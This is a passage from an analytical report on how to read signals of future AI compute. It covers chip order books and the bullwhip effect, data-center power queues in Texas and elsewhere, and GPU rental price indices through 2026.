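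Nvidia is also paying more, and it expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent this quarter. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. The same price increase can therefore raise Nvidia's commitments first and its customers' capex later, even if the number of chips stays the same.

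Companies that expect memory prices to rise again next quarter also have a reason to stock up now, which worsens the shortage and pushes prices higher. Memory makers then receive orders for more memory than their customers can immediately use.

### The bullwhip effect

Small changes in what final customers buy can become large swings in orders further up a supply chain. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) explains why this happens. In one of its examples, babies use diapers at a steady rate, but Procter & Gamble found that distributors' orders varied more than store sales, and that its own orders for materials varied even more. The article gives four causes. Companies revise their forecasts whenever orders change, order in batches, buy early when prices are low or likely to rise, and exaggerate their needs during shortages.

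The first cause can produce large swings even when everyone is honest. In this invented example, an accelerator maker buys from a memory maker, which buys from a materials supplier. Each company keeps one quarter's worth of stock and assumes that next quarter's demand will match the latest orders it received.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
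| Orders to the memory maker | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Orders to the materials supplier | 100 | 140 | 100 |

In the second quarter, the accelerator maker needs 110 units of memory for current sales and 10 more to enlarge its stock, so it orders 120. The memory maker sees its orders rise by 20 and adds 20 units to its own stock, so it orders materials for 140. In the third quarter, customers buy as many accelerators as before, but orders to the materials supplier fall from 140 to 100. A drop in upstream orders doesn't necessarily mean that people are using less AI, because it can also happen when final demand stops growing.

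Shortages also give buyers a reason to inflate their orders deliberately. Suppose four cloud companies each need 100 racks, but the manufacturer can make only 300 and divides them in proportion to orders. Each company gets 75. If one orders 200 instead, it gets 120 and the others get 60 each. The others soon order 200 too, and each company is back to 75. Orders now total 800 racks, twice the real need. If the manufacturer assumes those orders are real and expands its capacity to 600, the companies will take the 400 racks they need and cancel the rest, leaving a third of that capacity idle.

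Buyers can also place the full order with several suppliers and keep whichever delivery comes first. Lee and colleagues describe computer makers doing this during a DRAM shortage in the 1980s.

The network equipment maker Cisco made such a mistake during the internet boom, when it made large commitments to suppliers so that it wouldn't run short of parts. When demand collapsed in 2001, its sales fell by about 30 percent in a single quarter, and it wrote down $2.25 billion of excess inventory. In *Inside Cisco's $2 Billion Blowup* (2002), the journalist Paul Kaihla describes how duplicate orders had hidden the problem. If three manufacturers competed to build the same 10,000 routers, each tried to reserve enough parts for all of them, which looked to chip suppliers like demand for 30,000.

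There may be a bullwhip effect in AI hardware. Nvidia's commitments have grown much faster than its sales, and ASML's customers are trying to reserve machines for 2030. But ASML's expected sales growth of roughly 37 percent this year is far below Nvidia's, whereas a bullwhip effect usually makes sales grow faster further up the supply chain. This is probably because ASML can't build machines fast enough. During a shortage, exaggerated demand appears in orders and prices before it appears in shipments.

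### Telling firm orders from duplicates

The most useful clue is what a buyer would lose by canceling. Suppose a company orders $100 million of chips. If canceling is free, it will cancel as soon as the chips are worth less than $100 million to it. If it has paid a nonrefundable $30 million deposit, it owes only $70 million more, so it will take the chips as long as they are worth at least that much. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, it owes the full price whether or not it takes the chips, so it might as well accept chips it can barely use.

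According to TradingView's summary, ASML now asks for large deposits to discourage cancellations. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, tried to win over suppliers by arguing that Nvidia was rich enough to honor its long-term promises. PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results* quotes him as saying that they can "take it to the bank".

Payment terms can also weaken a buyer's commitment. Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45 in the previous quarter, because Nvidia had given some large, creditworthy companies more time. These buyers may still be bound by their contracts, but they have paid less cash so far.

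The way a supplier allocates scarce products also affects whether customers inflate their orders. Lee and colleagues recommend allocating by past sales, so that customers gain nothing by ordering more than they need. Nvidia says it gives priority to customers whose data centers and funding are ready, and that it doesn't favor those who offer to pay more. Under that policy, a company that ordered twice as many GPUs as it needed would have to build or rent space for them before moving up the queue. An order tied to a particular building, with a delivery date and electricity, is therefore much less likely to be a duplicate than a general reservation for 2029.

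To judge an order book, an analyst would want to know:

- how much of the deposit the buyer would lose by canceling
- whether the buyer has to pay for a minimum amount, and at what price
- how late the buyer can reduce or postpone the order
- whether the buyer can resell the chips or transfer its place in the queue
- whether the order names a site with power available on the delivery date

Companies rarely publish most of this information, and totals can mislead without it. Kress put the cloud industry's combined backlog at $2.5 trillion in November, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. A lab that signs with several cloud companies adds to each company's backlog, and may not need all the capacity. Anthropic has such contracts, but it owes minimum payments on many of them (see the previous section), so its orders are firm even if it has overestimated its needs.

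A contract that is hard to cancel becomes a worse guide to demand as time passes, because the order stands even if the buyer no longer wants the goods. Buyers can also still order too much under a firm contract, which only determines who bears the loss.

Nvidia had made firm promises to suppliers for the H20, a chip it designed for China, without equally firm promises from customers. After the US government began requiring an export license in 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and for supplies it had promised to buy, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). Large orders that Nvidia had hoped for later that year never arrived, and VectorShift puts H20 sales in the quarter to October at about $50 million.

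### An upper limit on compute through 2028

Despite these problems, order books and factory plans give a rough estimate of how much new compute is possible over the next two or three years. An accelerator for 2028 needs a wafer, memory and packaging, and nobody can quickly build another leading-edge factory to supply them. If every buyer came to believe a takeoff was near, they could outbid phone and PC makers for existing capacity, but most of their extra spending would go to higher prices.

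The limit is approximate, because ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, and new chip designs can get more computing out of each wafer. Machines already in factories also far outnumber those ASML ships in a year, so a 30 percent increase in its annual output doesn't mean a 30 percent increase in chip production. To estimate the limit, an analyst would need the supply of the scarcest part, the amount each accelerator uses, the share available for AI and the performance of the finished chip. Errors in these figures could easily add up to tens of percent.

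The limit loosens a lot after 2028. Factories that companies are starting now will be producing by then, and the first phase of ASML's expansion in Eindhoven should open in 2029, according to TradingView's summary. Few of the supply commitments that Nvidia listed in August extend that far, so current contracts give little evidence of how much compute will exist in 2030.

Backlogs also do not set a minimum for how much computing capacity comes online, because customers may run out of money, governments may block exports, and finished chips may have to wait for buildings, transformers or gas turbines. Nvidia has already secured many of the parts it needs for fiscal 2028, but its forecast for that year still factors in whether data centers will be ready and whether customers can finance their purchases.

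The chips that do arrive could go to very different uses. Nvidia doesn't report sales for training and inference separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The company expects the main frontier labs to account for about 15 percent of its data-center revenue this year.

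## What do data-center power contracts and grid queues say about future compute?

Current chip orders give little evidence about computing power after 2028, but plans for electricity extend further. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, is working out how much power each large new customer can draw in each year from 2028 to 2032 (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). Power also takes years to add, so it limits how many accelerators companies can run, however many they buy. Most published figures, though, count requests for power, which can cost almost nothing to make.

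### From a request to a running site

A developer begins by asking the local utility for a connection of a certain size. Until recently, companies in Texas only had to fill out an information form to join the interconnection queue, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close*.

Engineers then study whether nearby lines and power plants could serve the site, and which upgrades it would need. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, set a minimum fee of $100,000 for this study, which is too little to deter most speculators.

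Next, a developer has to put up a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's current grid study, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. A one-gigawatt site (1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor) would require $50 million. Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated in August 2025 that an AI data center of that size costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so the deposit is only about a thousandth of the total. A developer that withdraws may get some of the deposit back. Under draft Texas rules described in Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, the utility would first cover its costs from the deposit and then keep 80 percent of the rest. If the utility had already spent $10 million of the $50 million, the developer would recover $8 million.

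A signed service agreement binds the buyer much more tightly. Since 2025, large new data centers served by AEP Ohio, the utility for the Columbus area, have had to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. After the buyer signs, the utility builds the substation and lines, often with the buyer's money. The last step is energization, when the grid operator lets the site switch on.

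| Step | What the buyer puts in | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | A form and some staff time | Almost nothing |
| Grid study | A fee, at least $100,000 in Texas | The fee |
| Deposit | $50,000 per megawatt in Texas | Part or all of the deposit |
| Service agreement | A promise of minimum payments | Exit fees or years of payments |
| Construction | Buildings, substations and equipment | Much of the money already spent |
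| Energization | Chips, staff and a monthly bill | The value of an idle site |

Utilities sometimes combine several of these steps in one figure. Dominion Energy serves northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. At the end of 2024, the company had about 40 gigawatts of data-center projects "in various stages of contracting", but fewer than 10 gigawatts had reached a full service agreement. For most of the rest, the customer had only authorized Dominion to start engineering work at the customer's expense.

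### Power purchases, gas turbines and transformers

A service agreement reserves capacity on the power lines. To secure the electricity itself, a company can sign a power purchase agreement (PPA), which fixes a price for a power plant's output, often for 10 to 20 years. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from an 835-megawatt reactor that its owner plans to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

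Power purchase agreements (PPAs) are a weak guide to how much compute a company will have. The buyer usually pays only for electricity the plant delivers, so it loses little if nobody builds the plant. Many PPAs are purely financial, and the plant may be hundreds of miles from any data center. The headline capacity can also mislead, because a one-gigawatt solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output supplies only enough energy for a data center with a steady 250-megawatt load. Adding PPAs to grid requests would also count some sites twice.

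Developers that can't wait for the grid can generate power on site, usually from gas. xAI did this at its first Colossus data center in Memphis. ERCOT says sites with no grid connection at all generally fall outside its interconnection process. The Texas queue can therefore leave out some of the most urgent projects, even though it overstates the total.

Buyers of gas turbines also face a queue. GE Vernova, one of three companies that dominate the market for large turbines, ended 2025 with about 83 gigawatts of orders and reservations, roughly four years of output at the 20 gigawatts a year it was working toward. Small turbines, engines and fuel cells arrive sooner but usually produce more expensive electricity. Sites also need transformers to lower the grid's voltage to a level their equipment can use. Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, put the average wait for a large power transformer at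 128 weeks in 2025. A company that wants to run a site in 2029 therefore has to order much of this equipment in 2026, well before it needs to order the chips.

### How many accelerators can a gigawatt run?

Suppose a site draws one gigawatt, or 1,000,000 kilowatts, and that cooling and electrical losses add 20 percent to what the computers use. Dividing by 1.2 leaves about 833,000 kilowatts for computing equipment. If storage, networking and ordinary servers take a tenth of that, 750,000 kilowatts remain for racks of accelerators. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU Vera Rubin racks draws roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on how hard the operator runs it. At 200 kilowatts:

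1,000,000 ÷ 1.2 × 0.9 ÷ 200 × 72 = 270,000 GPUs

Depending on how much power each rack draws, the site could run between about 235,000 and 285,000 of the newer GPUs. A rack from the previous generation draws about 140 kilowatts, so the same site could run about 385,000 of the older GPUs, but it would do less computing with them because the newer chips do more calculations per watt. Growth in gigawatts therefore understates growth in compute whenever companies move to a more efficient chip.

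### The Texas queue

ERCOT's queue of large loads (big new electricity users) grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT (2026) told the Texas Senate that the queue had reached about 474 gigawatts by June 2026, around 90 percent of it for data centers. The state's record peak demand is 91 gigawatts.

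The data centers in that queue could run about 115 million Vera Rubin GPUs. Even at Huang's lower figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $21 trillion, or 22 times what TrendForce expects the nine largest cloud companies to spend worldwide in 2026. Developers clearly won't build most of them in the next few years.

The figures for later stages are much smaller:

| Large loads in Texas | Gigawatts |
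|---|---|
| All requests, June 2026 | 474 |
| Eligible for the current grid study, late July | 205 |
| Approved to switch on, July | 9.5 |
| In use, July | 4.4 |

The last two figures come from ERCOT's July overview (2026), which measures use by adding up each site's peak consumption that month. Less than half of the approved capacity was in use, probably in part because data centers fill up gradually. Large loads also include crypto miners and factories, so AI used less than 4.4 gigawatts.

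The grid study, Batch Zero, is ERCOT's first attempt to assess large projects together instead of one at a time. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains that many projects with finished studies will keep the capacity already set aside for them, while others will get whatever share the grid can reliably supply. By Vegas's figures, the first group totals 65 gigawatts and the second 114, with 25 still to be decided. Another 274 gigawatts, from 315 projects, had no qualifying study. These projects averaged about 870 megawatts each, twice as much as those in the first group, possibly because developers can request a large amount as easily as a small one.

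As of April, ERCOT had approved about 9.1 gigawatts to switch on, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Over roughly the next three months, the queue grew by about 28 gigawatts, while approved capacity grew by less than half a gigawatt.

Forecasts based on such requests can be implausible. In April, ERCOT (2026) published a preliminary forecast that demand would reach 368 gigawatts by 2032, four times the current record. Peak demand would have to rise by about 46 gigawatts a year, whereas Texas added only about 23 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025. ERCOT considered scaling the requests down by the share of earlier projects that had connected, but decided instead to rely on projects that qualified for Batch Zero.

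### PJM and the utilities' forecasts

PJM, the grid operator for 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C., has no single queue like ERCOT's. Data centers apply to their local utilities, which report expected demand to PJM. In January 2026, PJM forecast that its summer peak would rise from about 156 gigawatts to 222 gigawatts by 2036, mainly because of data centers. But it lowered its forecast for the next few years, partly because it had begun vetting the utilities' data-center figures more strictly.

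Nationally, too, utilities expect more data-center capacity than the industry seems able to build. In November 2025, Grid Strategies, a consultancy, found that utilities' forecasts implied about 90 gigawatts of data-center growth by 2030, compared with about 65 gigawatts in market analysts' estimates. Even 65 gigawatts would be enough for more than 17 million accelerators, at 270,000 per gigawatt.

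### Why queues overstate demand

Developers often request grid connections for the same project from several utilities, much as a chip buyer might place the same order with several suppliers. If a company needs one 500-megawatt site and applies in Texas, Ohio and Virginia, planning to choose whichever utility can serve it first, the three queues together show 1,500 megawatts of requests for a 500-megawatt project. A landowner hoping to attract the same company may add another 500. Each request looks plausible to the utility that receives it, and no utility can easily see the other filings.

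Some applicants have no plan to run a data center. A site with a promised grid connection is worth more than one without, so speculators apply early and hope to sell their place in the queue. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, describing the queues as "overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT" because of speculation. Vistra profits from rising electricity demand, so it has little obvious reason to understate that demand.

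One utility's filings can also make a state's total jump. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the spring jump to a wave of requests from Oncor, which serves the Dallas area. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that Oncor's queue held 293 gigawatts of data centers and 19 gigawatts of other large loads by the end of September. Oncor submitted only 45 gigawatts for Batch Zero, about a seventh of its queue.

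Doubts remained even about the projects that qualified for Batch Zero. In August the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data-center projects. ERCOT sent questions to the developers of 465 large loads, then had to send a second round to 80 percent of the developers whose answers it had reviewed. According to Nexithon Technologies, common problems included missing proof that the developer controlled the site and no evidence of orders for equipment with long delivery times. ERCOT is due to report its findings on December 10, 2026.

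AEP Ohio provides the clearest measure of how much a queue can shrink. After state regulators approved its minimum-payment terms in 2025, requests from data centers fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The 17 gigawatts that disappeared weren't necessarily all speculative, since some developers may have moved to states with easier terms or decided to generate their own power. If Texas's queue shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 474 gigawatts to about 205, which happens to match the amount eligible for Batch Zero. That would still be more than twice the state's record peak demand.

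Power plants have a longer record in grid queues than data centers do. By the end of 2025, developers had built only 13 percent of the generating and storage capacity that joined US queues between 2000 and 2020 and had withdrawn three quarters, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by Nexithon Technologies. At the same completion rate, the Texas queue would yield about 62 gigawatts of working sites. Data centers may have a higher completion rate because their owners have more money and are in more of a hurry, or a lower one because filing has been so cheap.

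Federal regulators are now pushing for stricter and more uniform rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission, while states oversee retail electricity service, and large data centers involve both. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission grid. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 FERC found most grid operators' rules for large loads insufficient and told them to write new ones. Texas runs its own grid and is largely outside FERC's authority. If the new rules require larger deposits, queues in other regions could shrink sharply even if demand for compute doesn't fall.

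### Counting from satellites

Nobody publishes a complete official count of AI data centers under construction, but Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project tracks the largest sites using satellite images and permits. Its analysts look especially at cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The number and size of the fans outside a building therefore give a rough limit on how much computing it can do.

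In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but Epoch AI's analysts could find enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts. A site can therefore be real and well advanced while running at about a third of its announced power. Satellite counts also can't show how many racks are working, and they can easily miss AI chips in ordinary leased buildings. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected five US sites to reach one gigawatt during 2026. Those sites are much better evidence of near-term compute than hundreds of gigawatts of early requests.

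### The 1999 forecast

Forecasters have badly overestimated computing's demand for electricity before. In *Dig more coal — the PCs are coming*, a 1999 *Forbes* article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that the internet already used about 8 percent of US electricity. They put computing as a whole at about 13 percent and thought it reasonable to expect that share to reach half within a decade.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that Huber and Mills's calculation overstated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. For example, it assumed that a typical computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, several times what most machines used. The laboratory later estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3 percent of US electricity, including the power used to manufacture it. Data centers used about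 2 percent in 2010 and 4.4 percent in 2023, far short of half.

The comparison with today is imperfect. Huber and Mills got current consumption wrong and projected the error forward, while utilities today can read a large data center's meter and are uncertain about sites that don't exist yet. Still, both forecasts became influential because they seemed to rest on physical quantities, though much of each total came from assumptions about how people would behave.

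Efficiency also weakened the link between power and computing after 1999. In *Science* in 2020, Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated that the work done by the world's data centers rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6 percent. Anyone tracking power demand would have missed nearly all of that growth. Accelerators have since pushed electricity use up quickly, but better chips or software could again let companies do much more with the same power.

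### When power hides demand

Shortages of power can also make demand for compute look weaker than it is. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem was now a shortage of powered buildings rather than chips, which could leave some chips in inventory. In such a case, a slowdown in new sites or even in chip purchases would reflect delays in supplying power, such as a late substation.

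The property company CBRE found a similar pattern among data centers for rent. Capacity under construction in the main North American markets fell from about 6.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 5.2 gigawatts in mid-2025, which CBRE blamed on delays with permits, zoning and power. Meanwhile, the share of finished space standing empty fell to a record low of 1.6 percent, which suggests that customers were not losing interest.

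Politics can have the same effect. During the Texas audit, ERCOT paused approvals to switch on data centers of 75 megawatts or more, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) reports an estimate by BloombergNEF, a research firm, that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion. That capacity is more than five times what ERCOT had approved to switch on by July, so many of those projects might have run late anyway. But a finished site waiting for approval can't use its chips, even if customers have already reserved them.

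On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local data-center measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) identifies Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These objections concern where data centers go and who pays for them, so the votes aren't evidence that AI companies want less compute. A developer that loses one site may request grid connections at two or three others, in which case local opposition would both slow construction and lengthen the queues.

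## What do GPU rental prices measure?

While a data center developer waits for chips or a substation, its would-be customers compete for machines that are already running. GPU rental prices track that competition almost hourly, whereas capex figures come out quarterly. But rental prices cover only part of the market, and different indices can give very different prices for the same chip.

### How companies rent GPUs

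Providers quote rents in dollars per GPU per hour, even for contracts that last years. On-demand customers pay a posted price and can start and stop at any time. Spot customers get spare machines at a price that changes with demand, and the provider can take them back at short notice. Index publishers often use "spot" more loosely to mean any short rental.

Most of the money in GPU rental is in longer contracts, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, an account of the market in spring 2026 by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Startups and smaller AI labs usually rent for one to three years. In the biggest deals, AI labs rent clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts (roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs) for four or five years.

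On-demand prices are a weak guide to demand because providers rarely change them, even as their machines fill up or empty out. When providers do change a price, they raise or cut it in one step. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contract prices the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because these contracts attract both ordinary customers and large buyers who need more capacity than they have reserved.

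### How the indices work

SemiAnalysis bases its one-year index for the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, on a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. It publishes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and its headline price is the middle of that range. The firm checks the answers against transactions, including a few that it arranged. These transactions give it unusually good information, but arranging some of them also gives it a commercial interest in the market it measures.

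The firm also publishes an hourly composite index. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the H100 version combines the survey with prices collected from cloud companies and marketplaces. It gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and rejects implausibly large jumps. These rules stop one bad quote from distorting the index, but they could also slow its response to a real spike.

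Silicon Data collects prices from hyperscalers, smaller clouds, data centers and private deals, and converts them into a standard hourly rate every day, according to 杨's *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. Its competitor Ornn uses completed trades instead of advertised prices, according to *Investing in Ornn* by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that has invested in the company. CF Benchmarks (2026) introduced another H100 index in July and said the market still had no widely established reference price.

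### From glut to shortage

SemiAnalysis has the longest public record of H100 rents, in dollars per GPU-hour:

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | – | $6.62 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out | $2.80 |
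| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out | – |

The middle of the one-year range fell from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, as many new GPU clouds competed for mostly the same customers. It then rose 38 percent in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026.

Over the same five months, the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80. Posted prices, especially at hyperscalers, probably held it down. On-demand machines had sold out by February, so some of those posted prices were for GPUs that nobody could rent. An analyst watching only the composite would have missed the shortage.

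Newer chips soon became much more expensive to rent. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported that Ornn's price for the B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in mid-April. Ornn's H100 price reached $2.94 on May 25 and then fell by 3 to 9 percent, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95. The two H100 prices come from different measures, but H100 rents seem to have ended November close to their May peak.

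Spot rents for the B200 were 28 percent higher in November than in May, according to Silicon Data figures reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The increase was much larger than for the older H100 and A100.

The spot price of GPUs can double in six weeks even if total demand for computing grows much less. Suppose providers have 100,000 GPUs, of which 98,000 are on long contracts and 2,000 are available for short rentals. If customers who had wanted 100,000 GPUs now want 101,000, total demand has risen by only 1 percent, but customers now want 3,000 short-term rentals when only 2,000 are available. The spot price has to rise until a third of that short-term demand goes away.

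### Why rents on old chips normally fall

A GPU usually loses rental value as better ones appear. Suppose a new GPU does three times as much work per hour as an old one and rents for $6 an hour. A customer who can use either won't pay more than $2 an hour for the old one. If more new GPUs arrive and their rent falls to $4.50, that limit falls to $1.50, even though the old GPU works as well as before.

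By spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 rentals at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Most of the industry had expected H100 rental prices to fall once Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers, and financial analysts had criticized cloud companies for assuming in their accounts that GPUs would stay useful for six years.

The price of a new chip limits the rent on an old one only if customers can get the new chip. When Blackwell GPUs are sold out, the alternative to an H100 may be no GPU. Some customers also had good reasons to choose the H100, which SemiAnalysis says could still be the best value for training. Rising rents on old chips are therefore stronger evidence of a general shortage than rising rents on the newest chip, which might only reflect that chip's popularity.

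### Why the measures disagree

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53, 29 percent higher. Both figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which warns against comparing them directly. The median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a small provider counted about as much as a large one, and it can include advertised prices that nobody pays. The transaction index gave more weight to bigger rentals, where customers are more likely to negotiate a discount.

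Prices also depend on the type of seller. SemiAnalysis has found that hyperscalers charge more than neoclouds because they mainly serve large businesses. In spring 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s on Amazon's cloud, nearly three times Ornn's April price.

B200 prices in November were just as uncertain. EconoTimes put the "implied" price at $9.52 on November 28. Applying Silicon Data's 28 percent increase to Ornn's April price of $4.95 would give only about $6.30. That calculation mixes two indices and slightly different dates, but the gap seems too large for both sources to be describing the same rentals.

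EconoTimes doesn't explain how it derived its implied prices, and some look odd. It put the H200 at $6.88, up 14.7 percent in a week and more than twice the H100's $2.95, although the two chips have the same processor and differ mainly in memory. Such prices may come from a handful of quotes, so they are better evidence that some customers are desperate than of what a typical customer pays.

Payment terms can also hide a price increase. In July, Nishball, Cheang and Fong knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals, some of which wanted up to 100 percent of the payment upfront (*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, 2026). SemiAnalysis' one-year prices assume the customer prepays about 25 percent. A customer who prepays everything at the same hourly rate is giving the provider an interest-free loan, which may even fund the hardware.

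An analyst can avoid some of these problems by following one index over time and never combining its level with that of another. Even then, the index can change because the mix of sellers or contracts in its sample has changed.

### Why did rents rise in 2026?

Several explanations are plausible, and they predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Contract length | Chip age | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
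| More use, especially by AI agents | All rents rise, short ones most if providers are full | New chips rise most, and old ones take the overflow | High, with rented GPUs busy |
| Late delivery of new GPUs | Short rents rise most, because relief is coming | Old chips rise too, because they are already installed | High |
| More expensive components | Long contracts for new clusters rise most | New chips rise first | No change, or lower |
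| Hoarding | Long contracts rise too, as customers reserve early | Anything available rises | Nearly all GPUs rented, some idle |
| Tighter lending | Short rents rise most, because lenders prefer long contracts | New chips rise most, because owners have already financed old ones | High |

There is good evidence that use increased. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later, largely because of demand for its coding agent, Claude Code. Agents take many steps and often run in parallel, so one request can use much more GPU time than a chatbot question. Image and video generation added to demand early in the year.

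Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 rental prices. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI companies release major models so often that almost any jump would follow one fairly closely.

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that customers paid for 79 percent more tokens in November than in October, while GPU rental prices also rose. But the average price per token fell by 39 percent, and spending grew by only 8 percent. If customers moved to smaller models, the GPU time needed may have grown by far less than 79 percent.

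Expensive components alone can't explain the rise in H100 rents. An H100 installed in 2023 doesn't need new memory, and its owner would presumably have charged 38 percent more already if it could have. The owner could raise the price only because customers had no alternative. Higher component prices probably contributed to the lack of alternatives by limiting new supply. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for some types of memory were heading for four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters.

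Late deliveries made the shortage worse but probably didn't cause all of it. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. B200 rents were higher in November than in May, so supply still hadn't caught up with demand. A temporary delay should have let rents ease once the booked capacity was running, but new delays could also have kept them high, since Microsoft's equipment was still arriving behind schedule in the third quarter.

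Hoarding is the hardest explanation to test. Customers with on-demand machines kept them even after prices rose, and AI labs renewed their H100 contracts while they waited for newer clusters. Some customers sublet part of what they had rented, which suggests they had more than they needed, although subletting also put those GPUs back into use. The indices can't show whether customers were hoarding, because a GPU counts as rented whether it is running or idle.

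GPU rental prices could fall sharply without any drop in the use of AI. Suppose customers have rented all 100 GPUs in a market but are using only 85. If they stop fearing a shortage and return 10, providers will probably cut prices, even though customers are still using 85.

Lenders' terms help explain why short contracts became so scarce. Lenders typically finance 70 to 80 percent of a GPU cluster if a hyperscaler has guaranteed the rent for five years, but Nishball and colleagues found them reluctant to lend on other terms. A strong neocloud that wanted to rent out its GPUs by the year would have to borrow without that guarantee, at about 10 percent interest instead of 5.6 percent. In Nishball and colleagues' model, this cuts its pretax profit margin from 14.8 to 5.4 percent. Many neoclouds therefore prefer to build for one large customer, which leaves fewer GPUs for other renters.

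Nvidia has begun to fill the gap by guaranteeing some neoclouds a minimum income from their GPUs, usually for six years. In return, it takes a share of any rent above the guaranteed level. Nishball and colleagues give an illustrative case where the guarantee starts at $3.68 an hour and averages $2.36 over six years. The program should make more short rentals available. But a neocloud with a guarantee has little reason to accept less than the guaranteed price, so weak demand might raise Nvidia's payments before it lowered rents.

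Credit tightened further in November, after technology shares fell. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that some banks had become reluctant to finance more AI projects, even with guarantees from leading technology companies. Morgan Stanley's strategists had already warned that companies with lower credit ratings might have to limit their spending, but they expected the four biggest hyperscalers to keep investing as planned, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026). The November tightening came too late to explain most of the year's increase in rental prices, but it could reduce the number of new GPUs for rent in 2027.

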